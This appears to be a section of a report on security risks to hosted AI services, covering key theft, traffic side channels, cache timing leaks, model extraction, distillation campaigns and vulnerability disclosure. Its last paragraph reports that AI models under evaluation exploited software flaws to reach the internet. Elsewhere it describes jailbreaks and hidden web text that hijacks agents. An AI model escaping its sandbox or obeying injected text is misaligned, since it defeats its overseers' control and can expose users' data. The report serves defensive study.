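A company can also restrict which models its accounts may call. AWS's catalogue includes an example rule that blocks one named model. Like any denylist, it allows every other model, including those Amazon adds later. Brucato and Clark instead suggest a rule that permits only approved models across the whole organisation, whatever rights an individual account has. That rule would have blocked most of the calls in their case. Developers then have to ask before trying a new model, which may irritate a research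 team but hardly affects a finished product.

Companies that don't use AI services should block them by the same means, because thieves switch on services that are merely left off. Google advises treating any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident. Such an activation is a good trigger for an alert that pages on-call staff, because it is rare and comes before most of the cost.

### Spending caps

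A spending cap stops charges that a budget alert would only report. Sugue lists spending caps and quotas for each model among Google's recommendations. With Brucato's figures, a company that cut its quota from 500,000 to 50,000 tokens a minute and blocked three of the four regions would reduce its maximum loss from $46,080 to $1,152 a day, without having to detect the attack.

A cap blocks real customers as well as thieves, so a product that becomes popular overnight will go offline when it reaches the cap. Brucato points out that a thief can also take the product offline by using up the quota. Giving each product its own key and cap limits the damage to one product. It makes sense to set the cap well above normal peak usage and send an alert at a lower level.

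Caps also need to cover the whole project, because the intruder who kept creating service accounts would have avoided a limit on each account. An intruder with administrator rights can raise the limit or request a higher quota, so both actions should trigger alerts. METR found that some keys can't be capped, which providers could fix. Free or discounted accounts need caps at least as much as paying ones because nobody checks their bills.

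Cost alerts remain useful as a backup. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) argues that both the security and finance teams should review an unexpected rise in AI spending. The finance team usually sees the rise first but may assume it means a product is doing well. Morin told IT Brew that a thief whose usage is low may never cause a visible rise.

### Logging prompts

CloudTrail shows that someone called a model but not what they asked it. To see the full prompt and answer, a Bedrock customer has to switch on invocation logging, which can record both. This text may quickly show whether the wrong person is using a key. For example, if someone is generating fantasy stories with a key that belongs to an insurance company's claims system, investigators can recognize the misuse without studying network addresses.

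Logging may also deter some thieves. Brucato found that a widely copied program for sharing stolen access included a statement that it would not use Amazon keys with logging enabled, to protect its users' "privacy." This is weak evidence, because the people who run such programs can change them, but it fits the checks Sysdig saw in both of its cases.

Logging also creates a new collection of sensitive data, because employees and customers may type medical details, passwords or unpublished plans into a model. An intruder who gains access to the log can read every recorded conversation, which may be worth more than free use of the model. A company that turns on logging should keep the log in a separate account, let very few people read it and delete old entries.

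Monitoring token counts is less intrusive than storing prompts. Under Elastic's rule for long-term keys, analysts check how many tokens a call read and wrote, which CloudTrail can include without the text. These counts are enough to measure volume and notice when a program starts writing much longer answers. For an account that handles confidential conversations, token counts with alerts on unfamiliar models seem to balance security and privacy better than storing every prompt. In an account that isn't supposed to use AI, full logging has almost no effect on privacy, since there are no legitimate prompts to record.

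### Finding and revoking leaked keys

Secret scanning means searching code and other files for text that looks like a key. A company can scan its own code before publishing it, and a provider can search public sites for its customers' keys and cancel the ones it finds. Automatic cancellation is fast, which matters because thieves also search public code. It can break a customer's product without warning, but a key that anyone can read will probably stop being useful to its owner soon anyway. Scanning can't find a key that an intruder takes from a private system.

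Hugging Face expanded its own scanning after an incident in Spaces, which it disclosed on May 31, 2024, according to BTW Media. In its *Space secrets leak disclosure*, the company reported unauthorised access to the platform and said it suspected that someone had read some users' secrets. Developers store keys and other sensitive values as secrets to avoid writing them into an app's code, as ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* explains. The company did not reveal how the intruder got in or how many users the incident affected.

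Hugging Face revoked its own access tokens found among those secrets and emailed their owners. A Spaces app may also hold a key for OpenAI or a database, and only the app's owner or the other company can cancel that key. This is why Hugging Face asked users to replace any key or token, and why a leak at one provider can lead to LLMjacking at another.

The incident also led Hugging Face to make fine-grained tokens the default. Users can limit these tokens to certain repositories and actions. Hugging Face planned to retire its older tokens, which granted general read or write access. It removed tokens that belonged to an organisation, so each action could be traced to a person, and began protecting Spaces secrets with a system that manages encryption keys. These changes reduce what a thief can do with one token, but they don't help users who give a fine-grained token every permission to save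 time. After the intrusion of July 2026, Hugging Face had to ask its users to replace their tokens again.

A revoked key may not stop working immediately. HackingPassion, a personal blog, reported in May 2026 that Google API keys kept working for 23 minutes after their owners deleted them. If that is right, a thief could add another $736 to the victim's bill in that time, at Sysdig's rate. Responders should keep watching a revoked key's traffic until it stops, and switch off the AI service if the bill is still rising.

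## Leaks and model copying through the public interface

Some attackers can exploit a service's ordinary answers without a stolen key or access to the provider's machines. An eavesdropper can learn from the size and timing of the answers, and a rival company can train its own model on their content.

### The topic of an encrypted conversation

A language model writes one token at a time, and most chat services send each token, or a small group of tokens, as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. Engineers call this streaming. The messages travel under TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, which hides the text but not its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, express this as a simple sum:

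size of the encrypted message = size of the original message + a constant

An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record the size of each message and the gap before the next one. In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used message sizes to work out the length of each token and guess at an answer's wording (*What Was Your Prompt?*). McDonald and Bar Or at Microsoft tried to learn only the topic. This also works on some services that send several tokens at a time.

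The researchers had a language model write 100 versions of one question, whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers (programs that learn to sort examples into groups) on the sizes and timings of the replies, and tested them on 20 versions of the question held back from training.

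The researchers scored each classifier on how well it found the money laundering conversations without flagging others. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and guessing would score a little under 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. McDonald and Bar Or put the threshold at 98% in their summary, but their results table shows only 12 models above that. The best classifiers scored 82 to 84% on Google's Gemini models and 71 to 78% on Amazon's Nova models.

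Few real conversations are about any one sensitive topic, so the researchers also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms.

Microsoft (2025) cautions that the amount of test data limits these projections. Judging by the results table, each test included only about 2,300 unrelated questions. A single false alarm among them would equal a rate of more than four per 10,000 conversations. The eavesdropper would correctly flag only 0.2 per 10,000 on average, so more than 95% of the flagged conversations would be innocent. The test was therefore too small to show that the attack would work for mass surveillance. The attack is more worrying for a person already under suspicion, because an eavesdropper can watch many of that person's conversations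 and combine the results.

### What hiding the pattern costs

A provider can't detect this attack, because the eavesdropper never contacts its servers. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack, but a passive listener would leave no trace. The provider can only make the traffic less informative. McDonald and Bar Or tried three ways of reducing the leak with GPT-4o mini, which proved unusually hard to protect.

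| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Send tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Insert dummy messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The reductions matter more when the topic is rare, even though they look small. Three unprotected models on Microsoft's cloud scored around 90%, and in the projection an eavesdropper would have had at least 40 false alarms for each correct detection on those models. Grouping tokens worked much better on most other models. A provider can get stronger protection by making every message the same size and sending them at a fixed rate, but this uses a lot of bandwidth and delays the answer.

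McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI changed their services in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied, adds a field of random length to each streamed message, and Mistral's has a similar effect. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk on its own cloud. Other providers declined to act, and several never replied. Their customers can turn off streaming, where the service allows it, or use a VPN on networks they don't trust.

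### A reply that comes too quickly

Response times can also leak information from one customer to another. A model has to process the whole prompt before it answers, and many prompts start with the same long text, such as a company's standing instructions. Providers save the results of this processing in a prompt cache and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way, so the reply begins sooner. If all customers share one cache, an attacker can guess a text, send it, and learn from a fast reply that someone else recently sent the same text.

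*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu et al., 2025) tested 17 providers for caches shared between accounts. The researchers generated long random prompts that nobody else could have sent. One account sent a prompt, and a second account then sent the same prompt and timed the reply. The researchers compared these times with the times for new prompts. Without a shared cache, both sets of times should follow the same distribution. The researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to measure the largest gap between the two distributions, and counted it as evidence of caching only if chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 million tests.

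Researchers detected caching at eight providers and cache sharing between customers at seven, including OpenAI. Caching can make replies much faster. In a run of identical requests to one of OpenAI's models, most replies took about 0.08 to 0.12 seconds, but some took less than 0.04.

The attacker has to guess the text starting with its first word, and a shorter match gives a weaker signal. The simplest use is therefore to check whether someone has submitted a known document or template. McDonald and Bar Or also describe work by Zheng and colleagues, who inferred the content of other users' cached prompts by sending many carefully chosen guesses.

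After Gu and colleagues reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing the cache between organisations. This change loses little of the benefit of caching, because prompts from the same company are the most likely to start the same way. Coworkers who share an account can still learn about each other's prompts, but they usually have easier ways to do that.

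### Recovering part of a model in 2024

A customer can also learn about the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries.

A model's last step turns its internal summary of the text so far, a list of *h* numbers, into a score for every token it could write next. It does this by multiplying the list by a large table of weights, *W*:

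scores = *W* × internal summary

The model may have 50,000 possible tokens, but if *h* is 1,024, only 1,024 numbers determine all 50,000 scores. If an attacker collects the scores for more than 1,024 prompts, the extra sets of scores will be combinations of earlier ones, so the attacker can find *h* by counting the independent sets. The attacker can then use standard algebra to recover *W*, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

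OpenAI showed customers only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, but let them raise or lower the score of any token. The researchers used both features to work out the remaining scores. They found that *h* was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found *h* for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering that model's whole table would cost less than $2,000.

Recovering the last layer is far from stealing a model, because that layer can't generate text without the model's many other layers. However, *h* gives a rival some idea of the model's size. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI stopped customers' adjustments from affecting the probabilities it reported, which made little difference to ordinary users. The changes made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out, since the researchers also had a slower version that needed no probabilities.

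### Training a rival on a model's answers

A company can build a competing model without the original's weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the original's answers. AI labs often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic forbids customers from using its model Claude to develop competing models, and it doesn't sell access in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its answer. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described campaigns by seven companies and gave much larger numbers.

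| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days |

The September report also names SenseTime but gives no figure for it. The periods differ, so the table can't show how fast any one campaign grew. Part of the increase may also reflect better detection.

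The companies mostly reached Claude through resellers, known as transfer stations, that run thousands of accounts under false identities. Some accounts used stolen cards or keys. A reseller replaces each banned account with a new one. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' ordinary requests, which made the campaign harder to find.

Distillers most want reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, because these show a student model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Providers therefore hide or shorten the traces, and distillers try to make the model write them out.

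### Signals that link accounts

Volume per account is often a poor signal. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account over a whole campaign, which one keen user could reach. In one case from the September report, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day. These customers were real people who thought they were using Moonshot's model, so their questions probably varied as much as any other users' questions. By contrast, Alibaba's campaign at its peak sent more than 800 requests per account per day, or one every 100 seconds day and night.

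Providers look for accounts that behave as a group. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent requests at coordinated times. Another sign is a harmless-looking prompt that arrives tens of thousands of times, with small variations, from hundreds of accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

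In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the advisory's signals, which include round-the-clock use with no idle periods, new subscriptions that reach their limit almost at once, and sudden changes in the data that identifies a user.

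Heavy legitimate use can set off most of these alerts. A company with a product built on Claude may attach the same long instructions to every request, and its customers may use the product at all hours. Researchers who compare models send thousands of similar questions, and METR's experiments were large enough to hide a thief's traffic. But an honest business has little reason to spread its work over hundreds of accounts with different names and one payment card. Evidence that accounts share a hidden owner is therefore more useful than any measure of how much they use the model.

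No single provider can see all of a campaign that spreads its requests over several clouds and AI labs. The agencies want companies to pool their signals, and Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and authorities. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the White House promised in April to share intelligence about foreign campaigns with US labs.

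Some copying does not show up in a provider's own traffic records. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and routing services that recorded users' conversations with Claude. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that such logs can come from legitimate accounts. A provider can forbid resale in its contracts with these services.

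### Making the copied answers less useful

Anthropic has made its accounts harder to abuse and its answers less useful for distillation. It tightened checks on applicants for its education, security research and start-up programmes, which fraudsters had often used. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing the full trace.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99%. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes the main ones:

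- New API accounts can't edit the earlier parts of a conversation that contains protected reasoning, and older models with weaker safeguards can't read traces from newer ones.
- Two classifiers look for requests that try to extract reasoning.
- Anthropic links accounts and bans them in groups, sometimes within two hours of the start of a campaign.
- It charges for some blocked requests, so that repeated testing costs money.

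Anthropic found that one company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different method, and then ran a larger campaign with the methods that worked.

Anthropic measured the results itself, by counting the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted on its platform. That count excludes distillers who avoid detection or move to another provider. Even a real cut of 90% would leave a large operation with plenty of data. If Alibaba's exchanges had fallen by that much, it would still have collected 15 million, almost as many as the three companies in the February report combined.

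The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports a false positive rate of less than 0.1%. Even at that low rate, a service with 10 million legitimate requests a day could block up to 10,000 of them by mistake. Charging for blocked requests makes these mistakes worse, because customers may pay for answers they never receive. In taking these measures, Anthropic also turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

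Providers disagree with some of their advisers about whether to notify a suspected distiller. The US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers or switching the account to a weaker model without notice. One argument for this is that a visible block helps the distiller learn what triggers it. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing, and a researcher could publish false results about the model. The agencies also report that distillers check the quality of what they collect, so they may notice the change sooner than honest users do.

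Anthropic chose visible measures against distillation when it released Claude Fable 5 in June. Willison (2026) quotes the announcement, which contrasts these measures with silent limits on developing competing frontier models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objected to those limits because Anthropic's classifiers had a history of flagging harmless requests and because model development is hard to distinguish from safety research. Both objections apply equally to silent measures against distillation. Visible blocks with a way to appeal seem better for uncertain cases, and providers can ban accounts when the evidence is strong.

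### The privacy cost of detection

Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it suspects resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. This makes it harder to run thousands of accounts, though a reseller with stolen identities may still pass. People with honest reasons for anonymity, such as journalists or dissidents, may also have to hand over identity documents.

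Detection also requires the provider to read what people type. Anthropic's September report describes one Moonshot user who was analysing camera footage of a tracked individual in Chengdu, and another whose requests exposed passwords from several Chinese companies. These people had not chosen to send anything to Anthropic. Moonshot bears most of the blame for that, and the public benefits from knowing about it, but Anthropic could describe their work only because it had examined their conversations. Providers could limit the intrusion by checking payment details, timing and network addresses first, and reading prompts only if those suggest a campaign.

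### How far outsiders can check the accusations

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to requests, and in some cases reports from other firms. In February, it said it had traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has published few of the underlying records. Publishing them would expose personal data and help distillers avoid detection, but without them outsiders can't rule out that a reseller or another customer sent some of the traffic. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

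The government's advisory dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of the models DeepSeek copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic's report of the same month mentions attempts on Fable only in its account of Zhipu.

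The accusers also have interests at stake. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls on chips, which it says the copying undermines. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had asked the government for help against Alibaba because existing controls don't cover distillation. China has rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware.

It is still unlikely that the campaigns are invented. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI separately told Congress in February that DeepSeek was copying its models and that Chinese firms used outside routing services to get around its restrictions. (The same article notes that many people accuse the US labs of training on others' work without permission.)

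It is harder to establish how much the copying helped than whether it happened. The US agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, while *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, treats the size of the benefit as an open question. Counts of exchanges can't answer it, because they don't show which answers a company used in training or how good its model would have been without them. An independent auditor with access to the providers' records could check who sent the requests, but would also need the accused companies' training data to measure the benefit.

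## How flaws in AI services are reported

Wiz told SAP about the gaps in its AI platform almost six months before telling the public. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor and publishes it after a fix or an agreed date. Vendors set most of the rules in their own policies.

### From discovery to publication

1. **Finding.** The researcher chooses what to test, within limits set by the vendor. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* tells researchers to go only as far as they need to demonstrate the problem.
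2. **Private report.** AWS wants to hear within 72 hours, by email or through HackerOne, a company that handles such reports for vendors. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks for the steps to reproduce the flaw and any plans to publish it.
3. **Acknowledgement.** AWS promises a reply from a person within 24 hours. Anthropic promises one within three business days, and OpenAI (2025) aims for the same.
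4. **Reproduction.** The vendor's staff try to repeat the result, then decide whether it is a flaw and how serious it is. AWS uses CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10.
5. **Fix.** The vendor decides what to change and how quickly. If the fault is in another company's product, AWS passes the report on, without the researcher's name unless the researcher agrees.
6. **Notice to customers.** The vendor decides whether to send one.
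7. **Publication.** The two sides normally agree on a date. AWS prefers that both publish at the same time.

The vendor makes most of these decisions. Researchers can pressure a vendor mainly by publishing, and some policies limit that too. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written notice. Its promise not to sue covers only people who follow the policy, so a researcher who published without that notice, even after a year, would be taking a legal risk. AWS asks researchers not to disclose a flaw until it has dealt with it, although its formal condition is only that they allow "a reasonable amount of time."

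### How long a vendor gets

Vendors usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before it is disclosed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularised this deadline. From 2021 the team also allowed 30 extra days for users to install a fix. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the team dropped the extra 30 days in November. The team's deadline will fall to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. Google has a separate policy for flaws that attackers are already using, and hardware flaws may still get longer deadlines.

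A long deadline is safe only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Anand also used a language model to turn a published fix for other software into a working attack in half an hour. Project Zero gives the same two reasons for its change, and adds that it now finds too many flaws to negotiate over each one.

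Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that its models find in other people's software. On January 1, 2027, Anthropic will replace its 90-day limit with shorter ones. It will aim to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or sooner if a fix comes out. A vendor that is making progress can get 14 more days. If a vendor doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent to publish, but may publish without it if the vendor fails to act.

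According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, vendors warned Project Zero that a sudden change to its disclosure deadline would expose unfixed flaws, could push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, and might lead some to stop trying. The researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that software maintainers were "just going to burn out and give up."

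These objections are strongest for volunteers who maintain open-source software. A company that runs its own service can deploy a fix to every customer at once, so it doesn't need the extra month for installation. Repairs can still be slow, as when SAP needed 111 days to finish. But Anthropic's policy for outside researchers has no deadline, and a lab that gives volunteers 30 days should probably accept a limit for its own servers.

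### Repairs that customers never hear about

When customers install software themselves, the vendor has to announce a security fix or they won't know to update. But the provider of a hosted service can fix a flaw without anyone outside noticing. For years, cloud companies disclosed such flaws only if customers had to do something, as Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledges. The flaws often had no CVE, so people had no public identifier for looking them up.

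Customers may still need to know about a flaw. If other tenants could have read a customer's files for a year, the customer may want to replace any passwords stored in them and check whether someone has used those passwords. Other providers that learn of the flaw can also look for the same mistake in their own systems.

In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to act. It cited new rules from the CVE Program, which recommend an identifier if a flaw could cause significant harm or if outsiders need to act. Microsoft also added a filter that lets customers hide flaws that are already fixed. Google Cloud adopted the same policy later that year, according to Kovacs in *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*.

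Both policies promise CVEs only for critical flaws, but Google has gone further, giving a CVE to a flaw it rated high. The flaw, listed in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for 2026, let users of Firebase Studio, a tool for building apps, download other tenants' source code. Google had already fixed it but suggested that customers who kept API keys in Firebase Studio consider replacing them. The bulletins give no CVE for another flaw, rated medium, that could have sent customers' logs to an attacker.

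A notice can also be hard to interpret. In February 2026, Google disclosed a flaw in Vertex AI that could have let an outsider steal or corrupt other customers' models. Google wrote in its bulletin that customers don't need to do anything, but that the fix is in version 1.133.0 and later. A customer with an older version could reasonably wonder whether they are protected.

AWS issues a CVE only if the flaw scores at least 4.0 on the severity scale and affects a publicly available product. The flaw must also either require customers to act or assess the impact, or be likely to become public. A researcher who intends to publish can therefore prompt AWS to issue a CVE, while a similar flaw that AWS finds and fixes itself may never get one.

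OpenAI generally issues CVEs only for flaws in software it distributes, not for flaws on its servers, which leaves out most of what its customers use. It could still notify affected customers directly, but other people would have no public record of the flaw. According to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026), Anthropic gained the power to issue CVEs for its own software and services on July 28, 2026. That power doesn't require it to issue one for every flaw it fixes.

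Wiz keeps an independent database of cloud flaws. In late 2024, Kovacs reported that it had nearly 200 entries, going back to 2008. Such a database can include only flaws that someone has made public.

### Testing a service that other people are using

Hosted AI services are harder to test safely than installed software, which a researcher can break on a spare computer without hurting anyone. A hosted service runs only on the provider's machines, alongside real customers' data. To prove that tenant isolation fails, a researcher has to get past it, which usually means reaching someone else's data.

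The safest way to test an attack on other customers is to open two accounts and attack one from the other, as Wiz did at Replicate. This works when the researcher can choose the target, but at SAP the researchers reached file shares that already held many customers' data. AWS tells researchers who come across personal or confidential data to stop at once and report it.

Many vendors offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. If someone else sues, AWS also promises to make it known that the research was done in good faith. But it keeps the right to act against "unauthorized cross-customer environment access." This makes flaws that let one customer into another's environment, the most important kind on a shared platform, the riskiest to demonstrate. AWS encourages researchers to discuss their plans with its security team first,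 which seems wise for any test of tenant isolation.

These promises have other limits. Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith, and its policy excludes people who live in countries under US sanctions. AWS says its promise doesn't bind third parties, and many AI providers run on rented machines. A test that begins inside a model on Hugging Face can reach Amazon's metadata service, and permission from one company may not cover the other's systems.

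Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. The policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and it has no force in other countries.

### Rewards and the status of jailbreaks

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. AI companies often run separate programmes for flaws in their systems and for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of questions. In the table, the payments for OpenAI's security programme, Google's AI programme and Microsoft Copilot date from 2025.

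| Programme | Scope | Top payment | Does model misbehaviour count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Systems and products | $100,000 | No |
| OpenAI safety | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of bans | $7,500 | If it causes real harm; ordinary jailbreaks don't count |
| OpenAI biology (private) | Universal jailbreaks on set biology questions | $50,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic security | Infrastructure and code | Not in the written rules | No |
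| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks on set biology questions | $35,000 | Yes |
| Google Cloud | Cloud products and services | $100,000 | Google has a separate AI programme |
| Google AI products | Harmful actions and data leaks | $30,000 | Jailbreaks alone don't count |
| Microsoft Copilot | Microsoft's AI assistant | $30,000 | Only with a security impact |
| AWS | Cloud services | None promised | Not mentioned |

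Hugging Face gave an email address for security reports in its July notice. Amazon runs a programme that pays for reports of flaws in its shops and devices, and AWS refers reports about those products to it.

Jailbreaks are treated separately partly because they are harder to fix than ordinary flaws. An engineer can usually trace an ordinary flaw to a piece of code, change that code and check that the attack no longer works. A jailbreak depends on what a model learned in training, and the same prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next. A company can train the model again or add a filter, but a slightly different prompt may still get through.

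This distinction works less well for agents, which can open websites, send messages and use a person's accounts. If hidden text on a web page makes an agent send someone's files to a stranger, the victim has lost data, whatever the technical cause. OpenAI (2026) recognised this in March when it launched its safety programme, which accepts reports of such attacks if they work at least half the time. That threshold filters out flukes, but it is high, because an attacker who can try the same trick on thousands of users could harm many of them with a success rate of 10%.

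The rewards are also uneven. Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that OpenAI pays at most $7,500 for flaws in its agents under this programme. OpenAI offers almost seven times as much for one universal jailbreak about biology. The larger sum reflects how bad the worst outcome could be, but hijacked agents are a more immediate danger to most customers.

Programmes that pay people to report flaws can require them to keep their findings confidential. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The company's public programme for infrastructure flaws does not require such an agreement. Anthropic says in the rules that it supports publication but wants to coordinate the timing.

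AI providers also depend on open-source software whose maintainers may have no budget for rewards. Huntr, a programme started by Protect AI, pays for reports of flaws in open-source AI libraries and model file formats. The hacking contest Pwn2Own, run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, added an AI category in Berlin in May 2025. Contestants demonstrate an attack on current software, and the organisers pass the details to the vendor. Wiz won $30,000 there for the second flaw it found in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Such contests cover only the products that the organisers choose.

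### One flaw in many services

McDonald and Bar Or notified many providers about the leak in encrypted replies, and several never answered. Anthropic's policy asks for separate reports when a flaw affects several AI services. A researcher who finds the same flaw in ten services therefore has to follow ten sets of rules, and some providers may learn of it weeks after others.

The alternative is a shared reporting service that receives one report and passes it to every affected company. National coordination centres already do this for ordinary software. There is a good case for doing the same for AI, because providers use the same inference server software and GPU drivers, and a prompt that bypasses one model's safeguards often works on others. Venables (2024), then head of security at Google Cloud, argued that AI vendors should share research on flaws in their technology.

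One objection is that more recipients make a leak more likely. In the spring of 2026, a researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared fixes. According to The Decoder, it became public within hours. But the people who published it had found the same kind of flaw independently, so telling fewer distributors would not have helped, though telling all of them earlier might have.

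Competition is a more serious obstacle to a shared reporting desk, because a report about one lab's weakness is useful to its rivals, and these companies already accuse some competitors of copying their models. The desk would also need staff who could tell which models a jailbreak affects, or it would send companies too many irrelevant reports. It would be sensible to start with flaws in shared software and in network traffic, where engineers can test each service for the same cause.

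Confidentiality agreements also hinder reporting. Suppose a participant in Anthropic's jailbreak programme discovers that a prompt that jailbreaks Anthropic's model also works on another company's. The agreement appears to forbid telling that company without Anthropic's consent. But Anthropic promises in its general policy never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other services. An explicit exception for private reports to other labs would resolve the conflict.

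### What the law requires

Four laws require companies that make or host AI systems to report certain problems, mostly attacks and harm. They seldom require a company to report a flaw that a researcher found first.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and devices sold in the EU | A flaw that attackers are using, or a severe security incident | 24 hours |
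| EU NIS2 Directive | Cloud companies, data centres and other important services | A significant incident | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act began on September 11, 2026. The act covers an online service that a product needs in order to work, such as the server behind a phone app from the same maker. It doesn't generally cover a service that customers use through a browser or an API. A company that sells the same program in hosted and installable versions may have to report a flaw in the installable version but not in the hosted one.

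NIS2 is the more relevant law for hosted AI. It covers most medium-sized and large cloud providers, so a managed AI platform usually falls under it. After the first warning, the company must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. A flaw that the company fixes before anyone exploits it is not an incident, so NIS2 doesn't require a report.

The AI Act requires a model's maker to report serious incidents, whether or not it hosts the model. The act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or major damage to property. The voluntary code of practice for model makers also covers serious security breaches, including theft of a model's weights, and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. Under SB 53, theft of the weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

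None of the four would have required a company to disclose a flaw in tenant isolation that it had fixed in time. To learn about such flaws, customers depend on the vendor's disclosure policy or on the researcher who found them.

### When an AI system finds the flaw

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation found unknown flaws in Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores the software packages a company's programs need. The models exploited the flaws in OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory to reach the internet, before the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff reported the flaws afterwards. This is an unusual order for disclosure, because a human researcher is supposed to stop once a flaw is clear.

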